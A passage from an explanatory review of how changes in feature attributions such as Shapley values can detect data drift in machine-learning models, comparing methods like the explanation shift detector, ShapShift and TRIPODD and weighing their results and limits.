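| Attribution of x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
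| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The predictions keep exactly the same distribution, so a test on outputs does not detect the shift. The attributions no longer overlap with the old ones, and the detector's AUC is 1, the highest possible value. But the shift does not harm the model, because the correct answer in this example is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise.

A tree-based model's output, by contrast, stops changing beyond its outermost splits, so it would return about 2 for nearly every new case. Its errors would rise, and a test on outputs would also raise an alarm.

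The example also depends on keeping the old averages as the baseline. If the software used the averages of the new data, both attributions would again run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the detector would find nothing. One formula in the paper's appendix does use the new averages, which cancels the shift the formula describes.

An important advantage of the method is that it ignores changes that do not matter. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on three features, one of which had no bearing on the outcome, then raised that feature by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs detected the change, but tests on the predictions and attributions did not.

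The detector misses a pure concept shift. A model that used only unemployment would have given nearly the same predictions and attributions in August 2020 as in early 2009, although far fewer mortgages were delinquent in 2020. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept shift without labels or predict a loss of accuracy.

Once labels arrive, a developer can train a second model on them and compare the two models' attributions. In another simulation, the outcome changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂². The inputs, outcomes and predictions each kept the same distribution, but the attributions changed. The developer can therefore detect that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, but only after waiting for labels, which the alarm was supposed to avoid.

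### The version of the Shapley value matters

The detector reliably ignores features the model doesn't use only if the Shapley values use independent filling. For example, the lender's model uses only unemployment. In a past quarter with 10 per cent unemployment and falling house prices, independent filling gives 2 to unemployment and 0 to house prices, while conditional filling, which follows past correlations, gives 1 to each.

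Suppose unemployment is again 10 per cent, but house prices are rising. The prediction is still 5, and independent filling still attributes 2 to unemployment and 0 to house prices. Conditional filling now attributes 3 to unemployment and −1 to house prices, because rising prices used to come with few defaults. The detector would raise an alarm about a feature that the model does not use.

Another of the paper's examples needs the opposite choice. A linear model adds two features, which were independent in the old data but are correlated in the new. Each feature separately keeps its old distribution. With both averages at 0 and both standard deviations at 1, the attribution of x₁ is:

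- Independent filling: x₁
- Conditional filling: x₁ + ½ρ(x₁ − x₂), where ρ is the correlation

With independent filling, each attribution keeps its old distribution. Only a detector flexible enough to pick up the new correlation would raise an alarm, and it could pick up that correlation from the inputs too. The paper's calculation uses conditional filling with the correlation of the new data. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the attribution of x₁ for a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 rises from 1 to 1.5 because the data used to compute the explanation have changed, even though the case and the model have not.

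The problem does not affect every model. Mougan and colleagues also simulated an outcome close to x₁x₂ and raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests of the two inputs found no change, while tests of the two attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. For an exact model of x₁x₂, independent filling attributes half of the prediction to each feature, so the attributions change under this version too. But the average prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2, so a test on outputs would have detected the shift.

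Mougan and colleagues compared the two versions on census data and found AUCs that agreed to five decimal places. This was a weak test, because both the model and the detector were linear. Chen and colleagues show that a linear model's conditional Shapley values are linear in the inputs if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. A linear detector can usually undo a linear transformation of its inputs, so the AUCs should agree even where the two versions attribute predictions to different features. The detector's coefficients for one task also barely changed, which suggests that the two versions gave similar values on these data. Tree-based models could give a different result.

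### Results on census data

In their main experiment on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained models to predict income using only records of white people. They then mixed a growing share of records of Black people into the new data. The table shows the correlation between that share and the strength of each alarm.

| Method | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test of each input | 0.99 | 0.99 |
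| Explanation shift detector | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ranking of feature importance | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The detector did well with both models, but so did the simplest test on inputs. The detector's advantage was clearer in a simulation where only the correlation between two features changed. It scored 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the distance between predictions, 0.18 for a classifier on inputs and 0.01 for separate tests of each input. The classifier on inputs may have failed only because it was too simple. If it was a logistic regression, like the detector, it could not have detected a change in correlation alone.

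Another experiment trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector could barely distinguish California in 2018 from California in 2014. Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the attributions for place of birth. In a version with linear models, the AUC for Puerto Rico was 0.74 when the task was predicting income and 0.79 when it was predicting long commutes. Knowing which features' attributions differ most helps a developer decide where to look first.

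None of these results shows whether the alarm follows the model's errors, because the experiments compared the alarm with the amount of shift in the data. The AUC also varied with the choice of predictive model and detector, from 0.52 to 0.63 for one shift, so a developer cannot copy an alarm threshold from another system.

### Other ways to monitor explanations

A simpler design ranks features by average importance and raises an alarm when the order changes, but ranking discards most of the information. When Mougan and colleagues raised the averages of two features by the same amount, the attributions changed but the ranking did not.

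Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that feature-importance rankings can stay the same while a model gets much worse. They added noise to several data sets and compared the five most important features before and after. They ranked the features in two ways, with Shapley values and with a small surrogate decision tree that they refitted after adding the noise.

| Data, noise and model | AUC before | AUC after | Shapley features in common | Surrogate features in common |
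|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, Gaussian, random forest | 87.0 | 87.0 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Consumer spending, uniform, XGBoost | 85.4 | 79.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian, random forest | 94.7 | 84.6 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In all three cases the Shapley features also kept their order. Zafar and colleagues prefer the surrogate because its explanations changed more often, but those changes did not correspond to losses in performance. Its feature list changed most when performance was stable, and only the order of its five features changed when AUC fell by 6 points. Decision trees fitted to two samples of the same data can also differ, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with drift.

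Noise in age and race had a more worrying effect on a model that predicts reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 38 to 70 per cent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features by Shapley value before or after the noise was added, so a reviewer who looked only at that list would have missed the change. The full distribution of attributions might have revealed it, but Zafar and colleagues did not test that.

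Zafar and colleagues' framework combines both rankings with a test on inputs and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. It raises an alarm if any of these four signals changes enough. It raised one in all 22 tests, including some where performance barely changed. Every test involved drift, and they acknowledge that they still need to measure false alarms.

Other researchers track how steady an explanation is over time. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, forecast each feature's typical attribution from its past values and score the errors:

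consistency = 1 − average of r² / (τ² + r²)

Here r is the forecast error divided by the typical variation in the series, and τ is the value of r at which a step receives half the maximum penalty. In a simulation with recurring changes in the data, attributions for one class fluctuated sharply while the AUC of both models stayed at 0.93 or above. These fluctuations would have been false alarms if used as a warning of lost accuracy. The index could also miss slow drift, because the forecast adapts to gradual trends.

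*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) is instead meant to explain a change in the average prediction after someone has noticed it. It uses the splits of a decision tree to divide cases into groups, then calculates how much each change in the groups' shares contributed. Suppose a tree predicts a default rate of 2 per cent for regions with low unemployment, 8 per cent for regions with high unemployment and falling house prices, and 4 per cent for regions with high unemployment and rising house prices.

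| | Old data | New data | Contribution to average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regions with high unemployment | 20% | 50% | +1.26 points |
| Share of those regions with falling house prices | 90% | 20% | −0.98 points |
| Average predicted default rate | 3.12% | 3.40% | +0.28 points |

The contributions in the table are Shapley values, which means each change's effect is averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made. If only unemployment had changed, the average would be 4.80 per cent, and if only house prices had changed, it would be 2.56 per cent. The average rises only slightly because these two large effects are in opposite directions and mostly cancel.

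For other kinds of model, one tree cannot account for the whole change, so the method reports the unexplained part. Across 250 shifts in US census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 per cent for every type of model. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, an ordinary surrogate tree with ten leaves left 73 per cent of the change unexplained, while a tree built for this purpose left 8 per cent. ShapShift explains why predictions changed, but does not show whether they got better or worse.

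A method that uses labels can look directly for damage to the model's performance. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes TRIPODD, which measures how much each feature reduces the model's error when added to different sets of other features. It raises an alarm if this reduction differs between old and new data by more than random reshuffling of the cases would produce.

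TRIPODD can detect concept shift because it uses labels. In one simulation, the rule for the correct label changed from "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, or x₃ is true" to "x₁ or x₃ is true". TRIPODD identified the features involved, while two methods that test only inputs found none of them. On real data, those two methods raised an alarm every time they could.

Panda and colleagues also retrained a model after each alarm and measured its average accuracy. On electricity data, retraining after TRIPODD's alarms gave an average accuracy of 77.6 per cent, compared with 74.7 for the next best method. But on airline data it gave 57.2 per cent, compared with 59.7 for the best method. TRIPODD has to replace missing features with zeros, so it may measure the model's errors on unrealistic inputs.

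In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to distinguish data collected before a change from data collected after it, then explain that classifier. This method doesn't use the deployed model, so although it can describe in detail what has changed in the world, it will include changes that the deployed model ignores.

### Does the alarm come before the failure?

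Changes in explanations could give an early warning if a model can reach the right answer in two ways. Suppose the connections in a network contain two patterns, A and B, and either is enough to identify the class. If A disappears, the model can still use B and its predictions stay correct, but its explanations change. If B later disappears too, the model fails. Szandala and Raczkowski tested whether explanations give an early warning in this situation.

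The researchers trained a model to classify small networks of 25 points, then kept it fixed for a stream of 130 steps with 64 networks in each. In most of the harmful streams, A weakened from step 55 to step 79 and B from step 91 to step 115. An explanation method gave each connection an importance score. One alarm responded when previously important connections lost importance. After it failed in one kind of drift, the researchers added another that responds when importance moves between types of connection.

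The table shows the median number of steps between the alarm and the point where the model's prediction sets started to miss too many correct answers. A negative number means the alarm came late. Each row covers 30 runs.

| Change to the networks | Loss of importance only | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A's connections thin out | 9 | 14.5 |
| A's points disappear | 13 | 13 |
| A's points disappear while irrelevant connections increase | 8 | 8 |
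| New points interrupt A's connections | −14 | 8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 | 0 |

The loss-of-importance alarm never went off in 30 runs with a harmless change, but it also never went off in the 30 runs with denser background connections, which break the prediction sets. The added alarm went off in 29 of those runs. The combined version gave one false alarm in the ten harmless runs kept for testing it.

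As expected, the warning depended on whether the model had a backup. Of the 30 trained models, 18 had one and kept an accuracy of at least 96 per cent without A. When A's points disappeared, the median alarm came 29 steps early for these models and 3.5 steps late for the other 12. A developer can check for a backup before deployment, but only if they know which pattern will disappear.

These results show that explanations can change before predictions fail, but the length of the warning depends on the schedule the researchers chose. No test weakened A and left B intact permanently. If one had, the alarm would presumably have gone off without a failure following. Such an alarm could still be justified, since losing a backup makes the model more fragile, but it would not predict failure.

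Early warning also did not require explanations. Szandala and Raczkowski set each method's threshold so that it gave no false alarms on the harmless runs. Across all harmful runs, the median warning was 3 steps for loss of importance, 5 for the combined alarm, and 8 for a test that only counted each point's connections. That test detected the denser background every time.

On real Bitcoin transactions, the alarm based on loss of importance went off a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, with no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The test that counted connections warned 32 steps ahead but gave two false alarms. This comparison favours explanations, although the researchers did not adjust the counting test's threshold for these data. They also created the drift themselves, first by removing well-connected neighbours of each transaction, then by giving illegal transactions the features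 of legal ones. The alarm responded to the removal, which did not cause the later change in features.

The same data include one real shock, the closure of a darknet market. The model then missed most illegal transactions, but none of the methods that work without labels gave a warning in any of the 15 runs. The change was sudden, so there was little time for a warning. Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that nobody has tested early warning on real networks that deteriorate gradually without intervention.

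### When the alarm is about the explainer

All the attribution methods above that work without labels assume the explanations are accurate. If an attribution does not reflect what the model computes, a change in it may come from the explanation method rather than the model. This happened in the correlation example, where the attribution for the same input to the same model rose from 1 to 1.5.

Szandala and Raczkowski found this problem in the first version of their method, which tracked connections by the labels of the points they join. Shuffling those labels doesn't change the network, but it changed the drift score by 0.69 on simulated networks and 0.83 on real ones. Grouping connections by their place in the network's structure reduced both figures to zero.

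Another problem was that a connection has no importance once it disappears, whether or not the model used it. To test for this, the researchers added a decoy, a pattern that weakened at the same time as A but carried no information about the answer. They ranked connections by how much importance they had lost. With uncorrected scores, none of the top connections belonged to the useful pattern, but 62 per cent did when the researchers divided each connection's importance by how often it was currently present.

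The main results, however, use a correction that divides by how often connections were present in the old data, so the score still falls when connections disappear. When the correction used current frequencies instead, the median warning after A's points disappeared was 6.5 steps rather than 13. Part of the longer warning may therefore come from the change in the network rather than from a change in what the model relies on.

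A defender of these methods can reply that an alarm only needs to be sensitive to trouble, even if it describes the model incorrectly. Amoukou and colleagues' model for predicting errors explained little of the variation in errors but still caught most harmful shifts in artificial tests. An unfaithful attribution could likewise be useful if it changed when errors rose and seldom changed otherwise.

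This reply is reasonable if attributions only need to raise an alarm, but simple tests on inputs are sensitive to changes too. Attributions are supposed to improve on those tests by filtering out irrelevant changes and identifying the features responsible, and both depend on faithfulness. Measured faithfulness can change as data drift, so a developer cannot assume that a method that passed a check on old data will identify the right features later.

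A fair comparison would use many data sets that drifted naturally and whose labels eventually arrived. Researchers would set each method to the same rate of false alarms in harmless periods, then count how many real drops in accuracy it caught and how early. The comparison should also include attributions from a different model with similar accuracy, and attributions scrambled between features. If these warned just as well as the deployed model's own attributions, a useful alarm would only need attributions that are sensitive to changes in the data, even if they are not faithful to the model.

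The features that a method names need a separate test. Panda and colleagues replaced each named feature with its average and measured how much the gap in accuracy between old and new data shrank. On one simulated data set, the gap shrank by 7.6 points with the features named by TRIPODD and grew by 6 points with those found by testing each input separately. But the gap can also shrink because removing a useful feature makes the model worse on old data. A stronger test would restore the old relationship between the named features and the outcome, then check whether accuracy on the new data recovers.
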